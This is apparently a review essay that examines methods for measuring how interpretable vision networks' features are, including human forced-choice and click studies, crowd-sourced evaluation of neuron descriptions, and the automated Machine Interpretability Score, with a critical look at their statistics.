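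Plausibility held up better in a similar check. CLIP was both the judge and one of the networks under test, which was a potential problem, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images and text. All seven judges ranked the two supervised networks at the top and SigLIP at the bottom, even when SigLIP itself was the judge. CLIP's position was less consistent, since one of the other models ranked it below both DINO networks.

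The network a feature comes from explains little of the variation in individual localizability scores. Colin and colleagues compared the networks with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which gave *H* = 118.4. Dividing *H* by the number of observations minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that the choice of network accounts for, which is 1.3% with about 8,900 clicks. Colin and colleagues call an effect of 1.2% "negligible" when they compare the two kinds of heatmap. The differences between the networks' medians can still be real and useful for choosing a network, but every network evidently has many features that people can locate and many that they can't.

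### Did the supervised networks have an advantage?

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may score lower because their training produces "superhuman" features, which work well but make no sense to people. The way the researchers selected features suggests a simpler explanation. They trained the SAEs on ImageNet photographs and chose the features that helped most to name ImageNet categories. The supervised networks learned to name object categories, so their most important features are likely to match things with everyday names. DINOv2 was never trained to name anything, so its clearest features might describe depth or scene layout, and this procedure would miss them if they don't help to name the object.

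The study also covers only the last layer of each network, where this advantage should be greatest because that layer comes just before a supervised network's output. The 2023 study sampled units from the whole network. A comparison of middle layers, with features chosen for a task such as estimating distance, could give a different result.

The SAEs could also have caused the gap. The researchers trained a second SAE for each network from a different random start, and counted a feature as stable if the second SAE contained a reasonably similar direction (cosine similarity above 0.5). The share of stable features ranged from 50% (CLIP) to 84% (DINOv2). Using only stable features changed a network's localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks still scored higher than all four foundation models, so unstable features are less likely to have caused the gap. But people never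 saw the second SAEs' features, so we can't tell from this check how much a network's score would have changed if they had.

### Confidence and accuracy

DINOv2 had the highest average confidence (3.68) but the lowest localizability and agreement, and the second-lowest plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network can seem easier to understand than it is. They note that other researchers have used DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

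This fits Leavitt and Morcos's worry that people feel they understand more than they do, but the evidence is modest because the networks' average confidence differs by only 0.3 on a five-point scale. With DINOv2 excluded, the most confident descriptions were for ViT-B, which also had the best scores for localizability and agreement. The result is a good reason not to replace a test with confidence ratings, but it is weak evidence that DINOv2 is especially misleading.

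### Task performance

Colin and colleagues compared the three interpretability scores with performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling every pixel of a scene, and deciding which parts of a picture belong to the same object.

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling pixels | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
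| Grouping parts of objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

None of these correlations is significant, and the researchers conclude that interpretability and capability are "largely orthogonal", or unrelated. Six networks are too few to support that claim. At this sample size, a correlation must be at least 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation of −0.77 runs from −0.97 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with anything from a very strong trade-off to no relationship. All six correlations for classification and pixel labelling are negative, which would be worrying if it held up in a larger sample.

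DINOv3 is better evidence that a network can be highly capable without having features as hard to locate as DINOv2's. It is one of the most capable networks in the study, and people located its features about as well as those of CLIP and the less capable ViT-S. High capability and hard-to-locate features may still tend to go together.

### Concentrated responses

The researchers expected features to be easier to understand if they respond in a small area, because the participant then has something specific to look at. They measured this with a formula by Patrik Hoyer, where *x* is the list of a heatmap's *n* pixel values:

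*H* = (√*n* − Σ|*x*ᵢ| / √(Σ*x*ᵢ²)) / (√*n* − 1)

*H* is 0 if all pixels are equally hot and 1 if all the heat is in one pixel. A heatmap of four pixels, two equally hot and two cold, has *H* = (2 − 1.41)/(2 − 1) = 0.59. Colin and colleagues averaged *H* over the nine heatmaps of each feature and then over the network's features. This average correlated significantly with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no such benefit from using local contrast to predict the scores of single units.

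The paper labels these as Spearman (rank) correlations, but they can't be. For six networks without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 35

where *d* is the difference between a network's two ranks. The sum of the squared differences is always an even number, so the highest possible values are 1, 0.94, 0.89, 0.83 and 0.77. The values 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82 are not among them, and neither are most of the other coefficients in the paper. Ties could produce different values, but the six localizability scores are all different, and ties are unlikely in averages over hundreds of features. The coefficients are probably ordinary (Pearson) correlations. The appendix on locality uses the same label and has the same problem. A Pearson correlation depends on the actual distances between networks, so one or two unusual networks can have a large influence on it when there are only six.

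*H* also does not depend on where the hot pixels are, so in the four-pixel example it is the same whether the two hot pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners. Colin and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps compress, since a few solid patches take up less space in a file than scattered dots. Networks with more compressible heatmaps tended to score higher, but the relationship was significant only for agreement (−0.88, against −0.64 for localizability and −0.52 for plausibility). The correlations are negative because a smaller file means better compression. The evidence linking higher scores to few hot pixels is thus stronger than the evidence linking them to hot pixels that are close together.

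Another difficulty is that RISE heatmaps influence both sides of the correlation. The concentration measure, the click scores and the positions of the squares that CLIP compares with descriptions all come from these heatmaps, which participants also saw as part of the explanation. If RISE worked poorly on one network, the heatmaps would be blurry and partly wrong. The network would then get a low *H*, and people would do worse on both tasks, even if its features were concentrated. The HSIC check doesn't rule this out, because it changed only how clicks were scored. An SAE computes a separate activation for every image patch, so a concentration measure based on these activations would give a more independent test.

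### Human-like categories

The last set of comparisons is between how similarly the network represents two things and how similar people find them. People see three pictures and either choose the odd one out or say which two are most alike. Coarse judgments involve very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine judgments involve similar things, such as two species of butterfly.

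Networks that better matched people's coarse judgments in the THINGS dataset had higher interpretability scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. In a second dataset, Levels, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Matching people's fine judgments had no clear relationship with interpretability (−0.47 to 0.26). Relying on the same parts of a picture as people do was only weakly correlated with interpretability (0.14 to 0.30).

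Colin and colleagues conclude that features are easier to understand when a network organizes the world into the same broad categories as people. They suggest training networks to respond in small areas and to match people's coarse judgments. This may well work, but six networks are too few to show which properties matter, and the researchers note that these two may be correlated.

The data can do little to separate possible causes, as a calculation from the published medians shows. A label that is 1 for supervised networks and 0 for foundation models has a correlation of 0.69 with localizability, 0.87 with plausibility and 0.94 with agreement. For plausibility and agreement, that is higher than the correlation for human-like categories, although the label records only how the network was trained. Almost any property that distinguishes the two supervised networks from the other four would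 therefore seem to predict how well people describe features.

The paper and its appendix contain 33 correlations between an interpretability score and a property of the networks. Seven have a *p*-value below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. After a strict correction for 33 tests, only the correlation between concentration and plausibility would remain significant, and it is one of the correlations in which RISE affects both measures.

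### Judging descriptions on more than the top images

Plausibility compares a description only with the photographs that activate a feature most. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way for people to check descriptions against photographs from a unit's full range of activations. Computer programs generate the descriptions, and participants only judge them. A participant sees 15 photographs and a description, such as "feathers", and selects the photographs that match it.

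The score is the correlation between the unit's activation *a* and the presence of the described thing *c*, which is 1 if the photograph contains it and 0 if not:

ρ = average of ((*a* − μ_*a*)/σ_*a*) · ((*c* − μ_*c*)/σ_*c*)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all photographs.

The six photographs ranked in the introductory example show why this is stricter. The top three fit both "birds" and "feathers", but across all six the correlation is 0.85 for "birds" and 0.95 for "feathers", because only "feathers" covers the feather duster.

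The obstacle is the cost of the ratings. Paying one Mechanical Turk worker to rate one photograph costs $0.004, so three ratings for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would cost $600 for a single description.

Testing a random sample of photographs would take less work but would often be useless. If one photograph in 1,000 contains the described thing, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no examples. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative photographs more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

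1. SigLIP estimates how likely each photograph is to contain the described thing.
2. The researchers standardize this estimate and the unit's activation, and multiply them. Photographs with a large product, positive or negative, affect the correlation most.
3. They draw photographs with a probability that is 80% proportional to the size of this product and 20% equal for all photographs.
4. In the final average, each photograph counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A photograph that was 50 times as likely to be picked as in a random sample gets 1/50 of the weight.

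SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. With importance sampling, Oikarinen and colleagues needed about one-thirteenth as many photographs for the same accuracy. The reduction depends heavily on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept, however. In simulations with 180 photographs per unit, importance sampling cut the average error from 68% of the true correlation to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognizes almost perfectly. For concepts that it can barely recognize, which most need human judgment, the error was 27% with or without importance sampling.

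### Combining careless answers

Online workers also make mistakes. In a test with ten ResNet-50 units whose descriptions matched ImageNet categories, 23% of their ratings disagreed with the ImageNet labels. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated 13% from five units with particularly clear descriptions. These errors matter most when the described thing is rare. If 1% of photographs contain feathers and workers are wrong 23% of the time, about 97% of the photographs they mark as containing feathers will have none.

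The researchers collect several ratings per photograph and use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the photograph contains the thing. A worker is right with probability 0.77 and wrong with probability 0.23, so each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same factor. The starting probability is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. With three workers, the results are as follows.

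| Workers who say "yes" | Majority vote | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | absent | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | present | 15% |
| 3 of 3 | present | 66% |

Two "yes" answers out of three would count as proof under a majority vote, but under Bayes' rule they are probably a mistake. Another version of the method takes each photograph's starting probability from SigLIP instead of using 5% for all. This works better on small budgets, but the result then mixes human and machine judgment.

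According to Oikarinen and colleagues, sampling and aggregation together reduce the cost about 40-fold. They tested five description methods on 200 units, 100 from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. Evaluating the 1,000 descriptions with 180 photographs and three ratings per photograph cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

Even so, the ratings were noisy. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer. On the simpler test with ten units, kappa was 0.77 among three of the researchers and 0.40 among online workers. Unclear descriptions caused some of the disagreement. For example, one method sometimes produced the text "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a rater could look for in a photograph.

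### Which descriptions did best

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to pick the best match from a list of words, and INVERT picks the category label that best separates high activations from low ones. In Describe-and-Dissect, a language model writes a description from the images that activate the unit most. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also edit images and test how the unit responds. Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, but here it could use only one. The table gives the average correlation over the two networks.

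| Method | 5% starting probability | Starting probability from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that Linear Explanations is the best method, probably because it is the only one designed to explain a unit's whole range of activations. They think the language models did worse because they relied mainly on top images and wrote descriptions that were too specific.

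Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the last column suggests. The tested version learned its concepts from SigLIP's labels, so the test is not fully independent of the method when SigLIP also supplies the starting probabilities. With the same starting probability for every photograph, Linear Explanations still beat three of the other methods, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant in ResNet-50 (*p* = 0.06) or in the transformer (*p* = 0.43). Oikarinen and colleagues also used the descriptions to find ResNet-50 units that could recognize categories from other datasets. Linear Explanations did best again, but was nearly level with CLIP-Dissect on one of the three datasets.

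Correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 seem very low, since 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Noisy ratings and units that respond to several things are two reasons. A third is that a description of something rare can't score high for a unit that responds to most photographs to some degree. Suppose a unit's activations are normally distributed, and a description picks out exactly the share *q* of photographs that activate it most. Its correlation with the activations is then

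ρ = φ(*z*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

where φ is the standard normal density and *z* is the activation, in standard deviations, that a share *q* of photographs exceeds. This gives 0.27 if *q* is 1%, and only 0.11 if *q* is 0.1%, which is the share of a single category in ImageNet's validation set. A perfect description of what activates such a unit most would still score only 0.11, because it leaves out the other 99.9% of photographs.

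Units that are inactive for most photographs don't have this limit. Oikarinen and colleagues found several in the transformer with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. They found none with a very high score in ResNet-50, where units respond to more photographs and more kinds of things. One ResNet-50 unit responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single-concept description could cover it.

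## Image-similarity models in place of participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that human judgments for GoogLeNet alone would cost roughly $25,000. That is too expensive for scoring whole networks routinely, so researchers have written programs that take the participant's place. These programs measure how alike two photographs look and pick the query that looks more like the maximally activating references, without naming or describing anything.

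### The Machine Interpretability Score

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which relies on an image-similarity model called DreamSim. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Its developers combined several existing vision networks and adjusted them to match people's judgments of which images look alike.

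For each unit, the program builds 20 trials in the same way as the 2023 study and then does the following.

1. Compute the average similarity of each query to the nine maximally activating references, and separately to the nine minimally activating ones.
2. Subtract the second average from the first. Call the result Δ₊ for the correct query and Δ₋ for the wrong one.
3. Convert the difference between these two numbers into a probability of choosing correctly:

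*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

4. Average *p* over the 20 trials to get the unit's MIS.

The constant α controls how confident the program's answers are. Zimmermann and colleagues set it using a random 5% of the units that people had judged in 2023, so that the machine scores would cover roughly the same range as the human ones. It is the only part of the formula fitted to those judgments, so there is little risk of overfitting.

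In this example for the feather detector, the similarities are invented.

| Query | Similarity to maximally activating references | Similarity to minimally activating references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan (correct) | 0.50 | 0.20 | Δ₊ = 0.30 |
| Kettle (wrong) | 0.22 | 0.34 | Δ₋ = −0.12 |

Here Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.42. The paper gives α as 0.16, which would make *p* only 52%. With that α, no trial could reach more than about 65%, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and so Δ₊ − Δ₋ can't exceed 4. Since the paper reports scores of 0.99, the program probably divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying, which would make *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−0.42/0.16)), or 93%.

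Once the program has embedded every photograph, comparing two of them takes almost no time. Most of the computing time goes to running the photographs through the network under test, which takes an average of less than an hour per network on one graphics processor.

### How well the score matches people

Across the units in the 2023 dataset, the correlation between machine and human scores is 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human scores. Detecting any further improvement in the MIS would therefore take more human answers. The correlation depends heavily on the similarity model, falling to 0.70 with DISTS and about 0.50 with LPIPS, both older models.

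When scores are averaged over whole networks, the correlation is 0.98. The paper calls this strong evidence for the score, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison has 14 points from nine networks, because people had judged two of the networks at several levels of difficulty. Less extreme queries lower both human and machine scores, so much of the correlation probably comes from difficulty rather than differences between networks. LPIPS also reaches 0.98 on this comparison, although it predicts individual units poorly. The comparison therefore does little to separate good similarity measures from weak ones.

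For a new experiment that provides better evidence, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the MIS for all the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The average MIS was 0.99 for the high group in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. They then recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk for the usual forced-choice task. People did significantly better on the high group than on random units, and significantly worse on the low group, with scores close to the predicted ones.

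The paper calls this a causal intervention, but the researchers only selected units and did not change any. The correlation of 0.85 in the new data is also not comparable with the earlier 0.80, since sampling only the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get. Still, the experiment was a hard test of the score. One would expect to find the program's worst overestimates among the 42 highest-scoring units out of several thousand, but people understood these units well.

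The score also works for synthetic images. Without any new adjustment, its averages for networks correlate at 0.95 with people's scores from feature visualizations.

### A survey of 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, nearly all from a public library of ImageNet classifiers. They estimate that scoring these units with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. At their figure for GoogLeNet of about $3.60 per unit, the total would be roughly $250 million, which is still unaffordable.

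The highest unit scores are about 0.95 in almost every network, but the lowest vary widely between networks. Some networks have a separate group of units that score just above 0.5, which means the references barely help in telling the queries apart. A network with a low average may still have many units that are easy to understand.

More accurate networks tend to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54 in the paper's chart (the text gives −0.5). But the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and MIS give up very little. No other network in the survey beats any of these four on both measures:

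| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| A version of ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 (small) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The ResNet-50 tested is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet and scores only 0.007 lower, so if there is a trade-off, it is small until accuracy is very high. The correlation doesn't establish that accuracy itself lowers the score, since accurate networks tend to be newer and differ in many other ways. The paper's full list contains scores of 0.985 and 0.39, which are probably misprints because they lie far outside the survey's range of 0.80 to 0.91.

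Linear layers score highest, followed by convolutional, batch normalization and layer normalization layers, though the gaps are small. The score also varies with a layer's depth. It starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises through most of the rest and drops again in the last tenth.

Under the superposition hypothesis, wider layers should be easier to understand. The paper's main charts seem to support this strongly, but they correlate averages over bins of layers, which removes most of the variation. An appendix gives the rank correlations without binning.

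| Layer type | Depth, 30 bins | Depth, ungrouped | Width, 5 bins | Width, ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Layer normalization | 0.85 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Group normalization | 0.00 | −0.03 | – | – |

Depth remains a moderately good predictor for three of the four types, but width predicts very little. Wider layers tend to come later in a network, so depth may explain some of the small effect of width. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that making networks wider could make them easier to understand, but the evidence is weak.

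Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training. Its average MIS was above chance before training, apparently because many units responded to colour. It jumped to about 0.93 after the first round, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy kept rising. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Examples of units whose scores fell sharply fit this explanation, but no participants judged the network at any stage.

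After one round of training, this network scored higher than any of the finished networks in the survey. A high MIS therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned much.

### Learned features and clusters

Since the MIS only requires a ranking of images, it can also score features that researchers extract from a network. In one layer of GoogLeNet whose units averaged 0.91, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) brought no clear benefit. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, an SAE with ten times as many features reached 0.922. SAEs may thus help most where the original units are hard to understand, although this evidence comes from only two layers.

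David Klindt, Sophia Sanborn and colleagues had tried a simpler measure in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). Their interpretability index is the average pairwise similarity of the five images that most activate a unit. It uses no queries or minimally activating images. A unit whose top images are five owls gets a higher index than one whose top images are two owls, a bicycle, a fern and a saucepan.

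Klindt and colleagues tested LPIPS, the similarity model behind the index, on the 2023 forced-choice task. LPIPS was given only the nine maximally activating references, and it picked the query most similar to any one of them. Its agreement with people's choices reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lower in later layers. They therefore limited most of their analysis to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, while the human answers came from networks tested with ImageNet photographs. They never compared the index itself directly with human scores.

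Klindt and colleagues then used K-means, an algorithm that sorts images into groups with similar activations, to find alternatives to single neurons. The groups had a higher average index than both the neurons and the directions found by several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder. They see this as consistent with superposition.

At least part of the result has a more ordinary explanation. A neuron's top images only need to share a high value on that neuron, while images near the centre of a K-means group have similar values on all 256 neurons in the layer, so the group's images would be expected to look more alike. The groups' advantage already existed in an untrained network, which can't have learned to store features in superposition. Training did change what the images had in common. Colour was the best guide to a feature's response before training, and category became more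 important afterwards.

The researchers also added the activations of pairs of neurons and compared the index of each sum with that of the better neuron in the pair. Most pairs did worse than the better neuron, but some did better, especially pairs with correlated activations. The 256 neurons form 32,640 pairs, and each index depends on only five images, so some of the best pairs may have done well by chance.

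The same analysis gave similar results for brains. Klindt and colleagues used existing recordings from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognizing objects, and from 159 neurons in an area that responds to faces. They also used brain scans of eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. In all three datasets, a similarity model predicted the responses of groups better than those of single neurons, recording sites or scanned points. In the brain scans, groups also transferred better between people and between sessions.

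This is weaker evidence for superposition in the brain than it seems. Recordings from a single site are noisy, so some of its top images will rank highly by chance. A group combines many sites, which cancels out much of the noise. Groups could therefore look more consistent even if every neuron represented only one thing. Averaging repeated responses to the same images would reduce the noise in single-neuron recordings, and if noise explains the gap in consistency between neurons and groups, the gap should shrink.

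### Finding the odd one out

*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes an odd-one-out task for similarity models, which avoids the choice between two extreme queries. In such tasks, the judge has to find the item that doesn't belong, such as a saucepan among images that activate a feather detector. According to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Chang and colleagues introduced a similar task for text in 2009, called word intrusion, in which people look for the word that doesn't fit a topic.

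AutoPsych's second task compares several units with each other to estimate how many different things they cover. Measures that score one unit at a time miss this. An SAE with a thousand nearly identical owl features could get an excellent average score even though those features cover only one thing in the network. The conference abstract by Issa and colleagues contains no scores and no comparison with people, so it is too early to say how well either task works.

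Issa and colleagues chose similarity models over language models because language models can only judge what words can describe. The automated judge that Chiaburu and colleagues checked with their survey on branches and water is a language model. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes a third approach, calculating separate measures of how clear a feature's theme is, whether the feature has several themes, and how much features repeat each other. The paper includes user studies to check whether people agree with these measures.

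### Elimination by machine

People can answer a forced-choice trial by elimination, and the MIS formula has this shortcut built in. Writing *s* for the average similarity between a query *q* and a set of references *E*, one can rearrange the difference as

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [*s*(*q*₊, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₋, *E*₊)] + [*s*(*q*₋, *E*₋) − *s*(*q*₊, *E*₋)]

The plus signs mark the correct query and the maximally activating references, and the minus signs mark the wrong query and the minimally activating references. The first bracket is the evidence from what activates the unit, and the second is the evidence from elimination. They have equal weight and contribute 0.28 and 0.14 in the swan and kettle example. If the maximally activating references were useless, the first bracket would be zero, and the program would still give the right answer a probability of 71%.

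Nobody has reported how much elimination adds to the MIS of real units. This could easily be measured by replacing the maximally activating references with middle-ranked photographs, as Colin and colleagues did with people. Dropping the second bracket, as the program by Klindt and colleagues already does, would remove the shortcut from the references altogether. The resulting score might match human forced-choice scores less closely, since people use elimination too. A high correlation with those scores is therefore no reason to think the MIS is free of their flaws.

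### Where a similarity model might go wrong

DreamSim compares whole images, and the MIS averages over all nine references, which could lower the scores of units that respond to several things. Suppose a unit's references show five birds and four vehicles, and the query is a bicycle with a similarity of 0.6 to each vehicle and 0.1 to each bird. The average is 0.32, although a person could easily match the bicycle to the vehicles. Klindt and colleagues' rule of using the most similar reference would give 0.6. Since the MIS predicts human scores almost as well as the noise allows, the problem can't be very common among the units that people have judged.

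Image-similarity models probably also handle abstract features poorly. For example, pictures that all contain a narrow gap between two objects may look quite different overall, so a model might give them low similarity scores even though a person could notice the gap after some thought.

Zimmermann and colleagues show eight units for which the MIS and human scores disagree. The MIS is higher for four of them and lower for the other four, and five of the eight are from DenseNet-201. The disagreements may come from noise in the human scores rather than errors in the MIS. Each human score has a standard error of around 7 points, and the largest of 767 random errors would typically exceed 20 points. Testing the same eight units with new participants would show which disagreements are real.

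The MIS is least certain for networks unlike those that people have judged. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* treats human evaluation as the gold standard and accepts automated judges only if they correlate strongly with it. The human data for the MIS cover nine networks, but the four networks with the widest spread of scores in the survey are of a type not among those nine, which mixes information between image patches without convolution or attention. Their lowest-scoring units may well be as hard to understand as their scores suggest, but no one has tested this with human participants.

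### Training a network to score well

Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to have a high MIS. This would require an approximation of the score that changes smoothly with the network's weights, because the ranking of images changes in jumps. They warn that the resulting networks might score very well while remaining hard for people to understand, and that mistaking such a network for a transparent one could be dangerous.

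For each unit, the score uses only the 200 most activating and 200 least activating of about 1.28 million photographs, or 0.03% of them, so training could make these 400 look very consistent while the unit does something else on the rest. Computing the score with less extreme queries, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for the whole survey, would make this harder. Training could also favour units that respond to plain colours, which are easy to match but may be of little use. Geirhos and colleagues have already shown that a network can be given misleading feature visualizations with almost no loss of accuracy.

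None of these researchers has trained a network to score well on the MIS. The closest they came was testing the 42 highest-scoring units in each of two networks, since picking the best of several thousand is a mild form of optimization. People did well on those units, which is encouraging, but the networks had not been trained to make their units look consistent. A proper test would involve training one network with the score as an additional goal and one without it, then having people judge both, including with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range.
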